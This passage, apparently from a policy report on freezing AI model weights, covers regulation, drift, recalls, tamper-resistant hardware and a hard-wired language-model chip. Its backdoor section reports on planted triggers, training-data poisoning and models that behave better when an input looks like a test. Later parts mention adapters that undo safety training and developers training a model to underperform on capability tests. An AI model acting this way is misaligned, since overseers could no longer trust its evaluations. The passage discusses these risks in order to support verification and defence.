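The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, published common principles in August 2026 in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The document would limit plans to specific changes within the device's original intended use, and would have makers withhold any change that misses its test targets. It is not binding, and some countries do not accept such plans at all. The insurer Medmarc noted in *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that the FDA's parallel 2024 guidance for devices without AI was still a draft.

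The rules for generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a score, are largely unsettled. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. In August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance, and took comments until October 19. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that some of the paper's 26 questions concern master files for foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. The model's developer would file technical information with the FDA once. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that such a file would not authorize the model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The FDA is therefore not considering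 a general authorization for any model, frozen or not. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has since put AI on its list of guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The European Union's AI Act also permits learning in service. Article 15(4) requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. For example, if a camera learned from its own reject bin, each good part that it wrongly rejected would enter the training data as an example of a bad part, and the next version would reject more good parts. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the Act's version of premarket review, after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the maker of a learning system specified at the first assessment. This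 is similar to the American change plan but less detailed. Carvalho objects that the Act does not say clearly what counts as substantial. Article 3 defines the term by whether an unplanned change affects compliance or the system's intended purpose, but does not specify how large the effect must be. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the point. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties on high-risk systems start later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties further, for medical devices until as late as August 2028.

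Aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that covers models trained before approval but not learning in service. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first formal rules on trustworthy AI. Industry committees in America and Europe have spent years drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning, and the drafts are also written for models that no longer change once on board. This caution makes sense because authorities approve a design and then expect every aircraft of that design to match it. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, the systems in a fleet would soon differ, and a test flight in one would be weak evidence about the others.

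### What freezing secures

The main benefit is that evidence keeps its object. Suppose an inspector shows a camera 3,000 defective bolts and it catches every one. A standard calculation then gives 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than about one defective bolt in a thousand, because a camera with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

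The camera's test result will still hold next year for bolts and lighting like those in the test, provided the network is frozen. Once the supplier retrains the network, even a day after the test, the result applies only to the old version.

Freezing a model also helps after something goes wrong. If the model is deterministic, an investigator can rerun it on the image that caused an error and reproduce the error. The manufacturer can combine reports from a hundred factories because they all concern the same version. If that version turns out to be faulty, its owner knows that every copy has the same fault.

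A product's name is weak evidence that the model behind it is frozen. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of how reliably AI models answer easy questions, mentions that Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hospital or factory that had built a product on the old model would have been running a different one without having changed anything itself. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file, is a better check because it changes if even one weight does. A customer can compute the hash of a file on its own machine, but has to take the provider's word for a model on somebody else's server.

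### When patients, scanners or surroundings change

A frozen model computes the same function for years while its inputs change, a problem engineers call drift. González and colleagues list several causes in radiology, including new scanners, different image settings, new groups of patients and changes in how a disease presents. They expect the performance of unchanged models to decline until doctors can no longer rely on them. Their article is a review and doesn't measure this decline, but others have measured it.

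Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues put together a collection of such tests in 2021. One tests whether a model can tell if a small patch of tissue contains cancer, using microscope slides of lymph nodes from five hospitals. A standard network was right about 93% of the time on new patches from the same slides as its training data, but only about 70% of the time on slides from a hospital not included in that data. The disease was the same, but hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the network relied on details of colour that a pathologist would ignore.

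Changes in patients can have a subtler effect. Sharon Davis and colleagues trained several models to predict kidney injury using 2003 records from American veterans' hospitals, then tested them, unchanged, on the next nine years of admissions. The models stayed good at ranking patients by risk but increasingly overstated that risk. A doctor who used the ranking to decide whom to see first would not have noticed, but one who treated every patient above a 10% risk would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

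The building can affect how well a model works as much as the patients do. When Google tried its software for diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand, nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Refusing to grade an image is a fairly safe way to fail, but patients whose eyes looked healthy to the nurse still had to travel to a specialist.

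Retraining is the obvious remedy when a model's performance drops, but González and colleagues explain why it seldom happens. Often nobody is responsible for noticing the drop. Reapproval is slow and expensive, and in July 2023 only seven of 35 European certification bodies in one survey could offer an audit within a year. Privacy law may also have forced the maker to delete some of the original training data, and a network trained only on new images can lose what it learned from the old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. An update can therefore make a product worse for some patients while improving its average performance, which is a reason to test each new version as a new product.

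### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls give some idea of how often authorized devices go wrong. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. Errors of diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and another 44 concerned devices that worked slowly or stopped working.

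The letter does not separate frozen devices from adaptive ones, but nearly all AI devices of the period seem to have been frozen. Its figures therefore mostly describe products whose models did not learn in use, and these products still had faults.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. That share could mislead, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The letter's survival figures, which allow for this, show that 3.4% of devices had been recalled by the end of the first year, 6.5% by the end of the third and 8.2% by the end of the fifth. The rate of first recalls therefore fell from 3.4 percentage points a year to about 1.6 and then to about 0.9. If drift caused most of these recalls, the rate should rise as devices age. The figures fit better with faults present at release,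 which freezing would preserve. But people also watch new products more closely, and slow decline may never lead to a recall.

Testing before release seems to matter more. Lee and colleagues sorted the devices by whether public FDA summaries reported a prospective trial, a test on existing data or no clinical validation. After they adjusted for company type, year and specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). A separate study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, also linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall.

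Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Company size may also explain the difference. Large companies sell more units, so more people have the chance to notice a fault, and they may report problems more carefully.

The count has other weaknesses. An "AI-enabled device" may be a whole scanner, so a recall for a physical or biochemical hazard (27 of the 182) probably has little to do with its neural network. The study also misses faults that companies fixed through software updates they did not label as recalls. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers, but did not say which it thought were wrong.

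### Right on average and wrong now and then

A frozen model can also be unreliable on the day it is released, in a way that ordinary tests don't reveal. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and added three close variants of each, for a total of 544 prompts. They gave each prompt to 18 models six times, without tools and with the providers' usual settings, so most models presumably drew their words at random.

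On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Under the stricter score, a model gets credit for a group of four variants only if it answers each variant correctly in all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models, a small one built for speed, scored 18.6%.

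Repetition alone explains some of the drop. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The leading models do better because their errors are concentrated on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on every attempt, and half from prompts that it got right on only some attempts.

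Determinism would affect only the unstable half. With no random draw, the model would give the same answer to an unstable prompt every time. That answer might be wrong, but a tester could then find the error in one try. The variants would remain a problem. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had exactly one bad prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. A correct answer to one version of a question is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model will answer a near copy correctly, even if its weights never change.

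These percentages exaggerate everyday failure, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but people and models fail on different things. Visual errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and factory inspection depends on those judgements. A supplier might save money by replacing a specialized inspection network with a general model, but the new model's score on hard mathematics would be a poor guide to how well it inspects bolts.

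### Behaviour hidden before the weights are fixed

All of these failures are accidents, but someone can also deliberately train a model to behave a certain way in response to a trigger that ordinary tests never include. Researchers call this a backdoor, and freezing the weights preserves it in every copy. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a network that read traffic signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign.

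Random testing is close to useless for finding a backdoor with a rare trigger. If a fraction *q* of the test inputs contains the trigger, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a trigger that turns up in one input in a million, 3,000 tests miss it 99.7% of the time, and an attacker would choose a trigger that never turns up by chance. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

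An attacker may need only a small amount of doctored text to plant a backdoor. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number hardly depended on the size of the model, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. It is less clear how many documents it would take to plant a more dangerous behaviour. The result still matters for review because a developer may not know what is in the text it has collected from the internet, and so could mistakenly but honestly declare that a model contains no backdoor.

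Hidden behavior is easier to find with access to a model's internals than by questioning the model alone. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. In February 2026 researchers at Microsoft described a scanner that looks for planted triggers in language models without knowing them in advance. It relies partly on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the doctored training examples, which the scanner can extract. It needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same response.

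Even without an attacker, a model that behaves better whenever an input looks like a test can pass a review and then act differently in service, even though its weights never change. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could often tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked the test about 83% of the time, somewhat less often than people did. A small network that sorts bolts has no apparent way to develop test-dependent behavior by accident, though its supplier could build in a backdoor.

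Freezing a model does make inspection easier in one way, because a single search of its weights and training records covers every copy. If a new scanner appears in two years, someone can run it on the same file.

### The factory camera

The camera over the conveyor belt is close to the best case for freezing a model. Its small network needs no random sampling, so the supplier can easily make it deterministic.

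A bolt-inspection system with a frozen network may still retain state from one image to the next, so the whole system needs checking. Many cameras adjust their exposure automatically based on the pictures they have just taken, so a run of shiny bolts can darken the image of the next one. This small piece of state, held outside the network, can change the result for a borderline bolt. The supplier can lock the exposure, but the camera will then cope less well when sunlight comes through a window.

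Suppose the plant makes 100,000 bolts a day and 1% are defective. In tests, the camera missed 2% of the defective bolts and wrongly rejected 0.5% of the good ones. On a normal day, it catches 980 defective bolts, lets 20 through and throws away 495 good ones.

Suppose a frozen model uses a camera to inspect a factory's bolts, and each day's output includes 99,000 good bolts and 1,000 bad ones. If the steel supplier changes the coating, the model may start to make mistakes. If it rejects 5% of the good bolts, 4,950 of them land in the reject bin each day, and staff will notice within hours. If it instead misses 20% of the bad ones, 200 a day go out to customers, and the only sign in the factory is a slightly emptier bin. A model that kept learning from its own verdicts could develop the same error without any change in the coating.

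The plant can catch this with regular checks. It can send 100 bolts with known defects past the camera each morning, of which about two should slip through. If 20 do, the fault must lie in the lamp, the lens or the position of the camera, because the bolts and the network have not changed. This is an advantage of a frozen model, since a network that was still learning could also be at fault. But the test bolts have the old coating, so they would not reveal the problem with the new one. To find that, a worker has to inspect bolts that the camera has passed. In a daily sample of 500, the worker would normally find a bad bolt about once in ten days, and after the change about one every day. It would probably take about a week to be sure that the rate had risen.

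Once the plant knows about the fault, freezing starts to cost money. The camera cannot adapt to the new coating, and no setting on it will make the network recognise the new defects. The supplier has to collect pictures, retrain the network and deliver a new version. If it has sold 5,000 identical cameras, all the plants that buy the new steel have the same fault at the same time, and each may need a new unit if the model is sealed into the hardware. In the meantime the plants have to inspect by hand, which is difficult for those that dismissed their inspectors when the camera arrived.

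A change plan would suit this case. The supplier could commit in advance to retrain only on new pictures of the same kind of part, keep the two labels, and release a version only if it meets the original error limits on both old and new bolts. The test could be small. If the new version catches all of 150 defective bolts with the new coating, the supplier can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 2% of such bolts. Each version would stay frozen until the next one replaced it, and an inspector would need to know which version each camera was running.

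The effect of the delay depends on what the bolts are used for. A maker of garden chairs can tolerate 200 bad bolts a day for a week, but a maker of aircraft seats would have to trace and replace them.

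## Tamper-resistant hardware

A frozen model stays frozen only if nobody can replace it. The plant that owns the factory camera has a motive to try, because a more lenient network would reject fewer bolts, and it has physical access to the camera for years. Physical integrity, the last of the five properties, depends on how difficult and expensive the hardware makes tampering for such an owner.

### Degrees of protection

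No known enclosure withstands an attacker with unlimited time, money and equipment, so engineers use narrower terms than "tamper-proof", a label makers sometimes give their hardware. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it, for instance with a numbered seal that tears when the case is opened. A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into, for instance because its circuit board is set in hard resin. A tamper-responsive device detects the attempt and reacts, usually by erasing secret keys it needs to work.

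The best-known scale for such protection is the American standard FIPS 140-3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). Cryptographic modules are devices or programs that hold secret keys and encrypt data. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and federal agencies in the United States and Canada accept those that pass. The table below gives the physical requirements for the standard's four levels, based on summaries by the chip maker AMD in its guide *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) and by the testing laboratory atsec (2019). The last column applies the requirements to the camera.

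| Level | Physical protection | A factory camera at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | Anyone with a screwdriver can open it, and nobody can tell afterwards |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and seals or other signs of tampering | Anyone can open it, but the broken seal shows |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating that resists probing, and sensors on covers and doors that trigger the erasure of unprotected secrets | Lifting the lid erases the keys, but drilling through the wall might not |
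| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure, with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature and against deliberately induced faults | Drilling through the wall erases the keys too |

At levels 3 and 4, the device erases keys and similar secrets. If a level 4 camera's network did not depend on any key, the camera might erase its secrets and still sort bolts with whatever network the intruder had installed.

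NIST describes the main goal as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. Whether a device's protection achieves this depends partly on how many identical devices there are. Suppose an attacker spends *F* on working out how to get into one type of device, then spends *c* on each unit and gains *v* from it. The attack is profitable once the number of units exceeds *F* ÷ (*v* − *c*). If preparation costs $500,000 and each unit costs $200 to attack and yields $1,000, the attacker breaks even at 625 units. The same protection would then be adequate for a product that sells 100 units but not for one that sells 5,000.

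The standard's requirements are meant to protect against adversaries such as hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and it warns that conformance is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure. Certificates also expire. Under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, all remaining certificates from the previous version of the standard were due to move to a historical list in September 2026, though agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems. An exemption that relied on such a certificate would have to specify what happens when the certificate lapses but the device has not changed.

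Tamper evidence is cheaper than tamper response, but it deters people only if someone inspects the devices. If the owner of 5,000 sealed devices has altered 50 of them, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the owner has altered only one, the chance is 6%. Seals may therefore be enough for factory cameras, where one altered unit does limited damage, but they are not enough for a model that could do serious harm from a single device.

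### Ways to fix a model in a device

Checking a signature at start-up is probably the cheapest method. The maker computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a private key that never leaves the company. The device stores the matching public key in permanent memory. Each time it starts, it recomputes the hash, checks it against the signature, and runs the file only if they match.

Many devices already check the signature on their firmware, the low-level code that operates the hardware, before running it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes this check, called Secure Boot, and rollback protection, in which the device keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware. Without rollback protection, an owner could reinstall an old version of the firmware, or an old AI model, that has a genuine signature and a known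 flaw.

An inspector can test a signature check by changing one weight in a copy of the file and confirming that the device rejects it. The check stops the owner from installing its own model, but the maker can sign a new one at any time, so the check alone does not keep the model frozen. If the maker signs the network but not the settings, the plant can still raise the camera's reject threshold. A check at start-up also misses any change to the weights in working memory while the device is running. Petrie and Aarne warn that physical interference with the check can make a device accept unsigned code. Common defences include repeating important steps and comparing the results.

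A distant regulator cannot see inside the device, but attestation lets the device prove what it is running. The regulator sends it a random number. The device hashes the program and model it has loaded, adds the random number, and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the reviewed model. Because the random number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old answer.

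The owner of such a device can still load a different model, but the device will then report a different hash. Petrie and Aarne make this point about the secure enclaves in commercial processors, protected areas meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. An enclave can provide evidence of what software it ran, but it does not stop the owner from running other software elsewhere on the machine. The owner could also attest with one device and do the real work on another, so the inspector needs a reliable list of devices.

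Attestation is reliable only if the key stays secret. In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks on commercial secure enclaves, some of which could be used to forge attestations. The chip makers had mostly excluded such attacks from what they promise their products will withstand. A cloud customer may accept that exclusion because the cloud company guards the building. The exclusion is poorly suited to an inert device, because the owner may keep the device on a workbench and may be the person the protection is meant to stop.

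Encrypting the weights ties the model to a tamper-responsive enclosure, which holds the only key, so the model file is unreadable outside the device. The device decrypts the weights and runs the model inside the enclosure. If sensors detect someone cutting into it, the device erases the key, after which the hardware cannot run the model and nobody can read the file. Someone could still alter the encrypted file without being able to read it, so the device also needs a keyed checksum that reveals any change.

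The sensors usually need a battery, since somebody may attack the device while it is unplugged. Petrie and Aarne discuss an alternative that needs no battery, called a physically unclonable function. The device measures physical quirks of its own enclosure, such as the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the walls, and derives the key from the measurements. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the right key. But deriving the key may take seconds, and some attacks call for a response within milliseconds, so a designer might have to add active sensors anyway.

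An inspector can examine the outside of a tamper-resistant device and request an attestation from it, but cannot read the model's weights without the maker's cooperation. The owner cannot read or change the weights either, but controls the inputs and how the outputs are used, and could train another model on those outputs (distillation).

The term "read-only memory" covers several technologies, some less permanent than the name suggests. Anyone who can switch off the protection on write-protected flash memory can rewrite it. Some chips store data in microscopic fuses, which the maker blows to record bits. A blown fuse is hard to restore, but unless the maker has locked the memory, someone may be able to blow more fuses and so change the data in one direction. Mask ROM is the most permanent, because the factory builds the data into the chip as a pattern that no electrical signal can rewrite.

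If the memory is readable, an inspector can copy it and compute the hash. But a separate processor usually fetches the weights and does the arithmetic, so an owner who cannot alter the memory may still be able to replace the memory chip or reprogram the processor to read weights from somewhere else.

Building the weights into the circuit removes this gap. If a weight is 3, the circuit is wired to multiply by 3, and no program can make it use another number. To change a hard-wired model, the owner would in practice have to get a new chip made. Optical networks go further by fixing the weights in the shape of a material.

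Such a chip may offer no way to read out the weights, which makes inspection harder. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of their security processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. The same approach should work for a hard-wired model. A factory prints every chip of a given type from the same masks, which work like stencils. An inspector could therefore check the mask design against the reviewed model once, then scan a few chips to confirm that the factory used those masks. The inspector could also run the reviewed model on an ordinary computer and compare its answers with the chip's. Matching answers would be good evidence against an accidental mix-up but could not rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger.

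### Hardware guarantees for AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for sealing AI chips, but it has a different purpose, which is to let states and companies prove how they use their chips without revealing their models. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work, called flexHEG for short.

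In this design, a secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The guarantee processors in each data centre count the operations, combine their counts over encrypted links, and sign a statement that the total stayed below the limit. The other country can check the signature without learning the exact total. The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for example by blocking a training run that would exceed the limit.

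If someone tampers with the enclosure, a mechanism erases the secret keys on both processors. It can also blow many tiny fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling the chip. The mechanism is independent of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on what a country promises. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify what a country has already done, because breaking into many devices would leave traces that inspectors could find. A promise about future use needs tamper response, because otherwise the country could openly break the seals and use the chips as it liked.

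Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of tamper-resistant hardware for AI chips is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. When they wrote, only four devices on sale had the top FIPS 140 rating, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken these four, though an older IBM device had been broken. Their makers publish little about how the protection works, and it is unclear whether the devices would withstand an attack by a government. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to dissipate a lot of heat and fit the equipment that data centres already use.

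Even a perfect enclosure would leave some problems unsolved. A guarantee processor could stop the training of any model that scores too high on a test of dangerous capabilities, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that resist this is a very difficult open problem. They also see no easy way to stop anyone from swapping the guarantee hardware out of a weapon once a war begins.

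Deployment would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chip maker started building the guarantees into its designs until the new chips displaced the old ones in frontier AI development.

A device that holds a single model could be much simpler than a FlexHEG. Its only rule is to run the program and weights with a particular hash, and it can check this without monitoring training runs. FlexHEGs have updatable rules because they must handle workloads and treaties that do not exist yet, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless it receives new firmware about every three months. In an inert device, that update channel would be the obvious point of attack, because whoever controlled it could install a different model.

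FlexHEGs would also mostly sit in data centres, which already have guards and cameras, and a country would have to tamper with many of them to gain much. The owner of a sealed camera or chip, by contrast, may be able to tamper with it unobserved.

The two designs overlap in what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A developer encrypts a model so that only approved flexHEG devices can decrypt it, and those devices run it only with its safeguards in place. An authority could regard such a device as holding a fixed model only if it trusted the people who approve updates.

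### A language model built into a chip

One of the four test cases, the language model built into a chip, is now a real product. In February 2026 Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, unveiled a chip called HC1 that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, gives the chip's speed as about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user, nearly ten times as fast as the best competing hardware. At about three-quarters of a word per token, it could write 90,000 words, the length of a novel, in about seven seconds. The company measured the speed itself, but it also opened a public demonstration.

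Most AI chips keep the weights in separate memory and spend much of their time fetching them. Taalas stores the weights on the chip in mask ROM. Bajic told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that a single transistor holds a four-bit weight and also does the multiplication, so the weights are in effect part of the circuit. A block of ordinary rewritable memory beside the ROM holds the model's working data for the current conversation.

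A finished Taalas chip "runs the model it was built for and nothing else", according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). To build a chip for a different model, Taalas changes two of the design's more than 100 layers, which takes about two months. A chip's owner therefore cannot swap its built-in weights, but Taalas can release a new version about six times a year under the same product name.

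The rewritable memory complicates this picture, because it can also hold add-on weights. Bajic writes that the chip supports fine-tuning, or further training, through low-rank adapters (LoRAs). Each layer of a network multiplies its input *x* by a large table of weights, *W*. An adapter leaves *W* alone and adds a correction from two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*:

*y* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

A chip whose built-in weights can never change may still behave like a retrained model if it also has rewritable memory. The fixed circuit multiplies the input *x* by the built-in weight matrix *W*. The chip then adds a correction, *BAx*, computed from an adapter in the rewritable memory that consists of two smaller matrices, *B* and *A*. The output is the same as if someone had replaced *W* with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter with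 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A* contains about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported using small adapters to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including one with 70 billion weights, for less than $200.

The HC1 as sold isn't a frozen model by the definition used here. It would qualify if Taalas permanently disabled the adapters, or if the chip accepted only signed adapters that a reviewer had examined. Taalas has kept the details of its architecture secret, so an inspector would need the company's help to verify either arrangement. Verification would be easier because the memory that holds adapters loses its contents when the power goes off. The chip must therefore load any adapter from other storage each time it starts, and a signature check could detect unsigned adapters at that point.

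Even without an adapter, the model in the chip differs slightly from the one Meta released, because Taalas rounded the weights to three or six bits each. Bajic acknowledges that this makes the model somewhat worse than it is on ordinary hardware. Test results for Meta's version are therefore only indirect evidence about the chip. A reviewer would have to test the chip itself or a software copy with the same rounded weights.

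The HC1 comes on a standard expansion card that plugs into a server. The owner can change what the server does without breaking into the chip, by swapping the card for one with an ordinary AI chip. A hard-wired model needs no seal to protect its weights, but the product around it may need one to keep the chip in place. The server can also save conversations and feed them back to the model later, or connect the model to tools.

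Larger models would take more than one chip. Taalas's next design, the HC2, is meant to hold about 20 billion weights, and The Next Platform quotes the company as saying that a model with trillions of weights would need a few tens of chips. An inspector would have to identify every chip in the set, because swapping any one would change the model.

Hard-wired models may also end up inside systems that are not fixed. In August, AMD (2026) announced that it would buy Taalas and combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics processors, which can run any model. 박 reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (2026) that the purchase closed on November 17 for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of it conditional. If a hard-wired chip drafts text and the graphics processor beside it determines how the draft is used, the public would learn little about the system from an exemption for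 the chip.

### Other copies, inspection and repair

Taalas chose Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was openly available, and anyone can run the same model, altered or not, on a good home computer. Sealing the chip can make that one device more dependable, but it cannot keep the model away from people who want to misuse it. With a closed model, encrypted weights could stop a buyer from copying the file out of the device, but somebody could still steal the original from the developer's servers.

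Sealing a chip does not make its outputs safer. If a user finds a jailbreak, it will probably work on every chip with the same model, and the maker cannot correct the built-in weights. The maker could put a filter in front of the chip or load an adapter that changes the model's answers. These add-on weights stop the HC1 from counting as frozen, but they are also one of the few ways to repair it without making a new chip.

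Tamper resistance that stops owners also hinders inspectors. FIPS 140-3 requires opaque coverings from level 2 upward, and a level 4 device will erase its keys even if the person cutting into it is an inspector. Inspectors can instead take apart a random sample. If 59 devices chosen at random all match the approved design, an inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the batch differ from it (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). This would destroy about 1% of the 5,000 factory cameras, but sampling would not help with a single expensive machine.

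Publishing the design would let outsiders look for flaws and deliberate backdoors before the enclosure is sealed. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design published, and suggest having processors from three manufacturers vote on each decision, so that no single manufacturer has to be trustworthy. But makers of secure hardware often rely on keeping their defences secret, and a company that has sealed its model to protect a trade secret will not want to publish much about it.

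Tamper response also destroys some devices by mistake. If vibration, cold or a failing battery set off a false alarm in 0.5% of the cameras each year, the supplier of 5,000 cameras would lose 25 annually. Less sensitive sensors would reduce these losses but make tampering easier.

The size of the enclosure affects repairs. A data centre could seal each chip, each board or a whole rack. Sealing a rack protects the connections between chips, but a technician then has to open the enclosure to replace a broken part. Sealing each chip makes maintenance easier, but the chips then have to encrypt whatever they send to each other.

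The law may limit a maker's ability to block updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, will require makers of most connected products to deal with security vulnerabilities, including through updates, generally for at least five years. The maker of a camera that accepted no updates could have trouble complying if the camera were connected to the plant's network. The maker might avoid the problem by sealing the model and letting the networking software accept signed updates, as long as that software could not reach the model.

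A replaceable sealed module is probably the best compromise for the camera. Some data centres already use security modules that an operator can swap without replacing the rest of the computer, as Petrie and Aarne describe. The supplier could put the network and its thresholds in a sealed cartridge with a serial number, and leave the lens, lamp and power supply where a mechanic can reach them. When the steel coating changed, the supplier would retrain the network, send out new cartridges and collect the old ones. An inspector could read the serial number and request an attestation from the cartridge. The inspector would still have to check the lamp, since a worker might be able to reduce rejects by dimming it.

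## Outputs without agency

A sealed cartridge fixes what the camera's network computes, but the plant's operators decide whether the network's output goes to a worker or directly controls a gate. An inspector who examined only the network could not tell which, because the ability to act depends on the wiring outside it.

### Where an output goes next

An output can go to a person who reads it, to a program that acts on it, or back to the model as part of its next input. It is non-agentic if it goes only to a person, who then decides what to do.

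Feeding outputs back is the easiest of these to overlook. Take a model *M* with fixed weights and no retained state, whose output at step *t* is *y*ₜ = *M*(*x*ₜ). A scaffold can build the next input by joining the old input, the output, and whatever came back from the outside world, *o*ₜ, such as a search result or an error message:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

If a scaffold adds a record of each step to the model's next input, the input at step 100 contains a record of the previous 99 steps. This gives the combined system a memory even though the model itself stores nothing between steps, and the model's behaviour can adapt to that memory through in-context learning. If some outputs also go to tools, the system can pursue a goal over many steps, so agency is a property of the whole system.

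A person can also do the scaffold's work by hand, copying a chatbot's commands into a computer and pasting the results back into the chat. This creates the same loop, only slower. The outputs still count as non-agentic as long as the person actually decides at each step whether to continue. If the person pastes without reading, the outputs are non-agentic in name only.

How much an action channel can do matters at least as much as whether a system has one. The camera fails the definition of an inert system because the gate it drives is an action channel, yet the worst any one output can do is send a bolt the wrong way. A language model connected to a command line, by contrast, can do whatever the computer's permissions allow.

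### Tools that only display their results

The best-known argument for AI without agency dates from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky was co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he criticised the research group, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that a very capable AI would have to be an agent. The relevant passage, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its example. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

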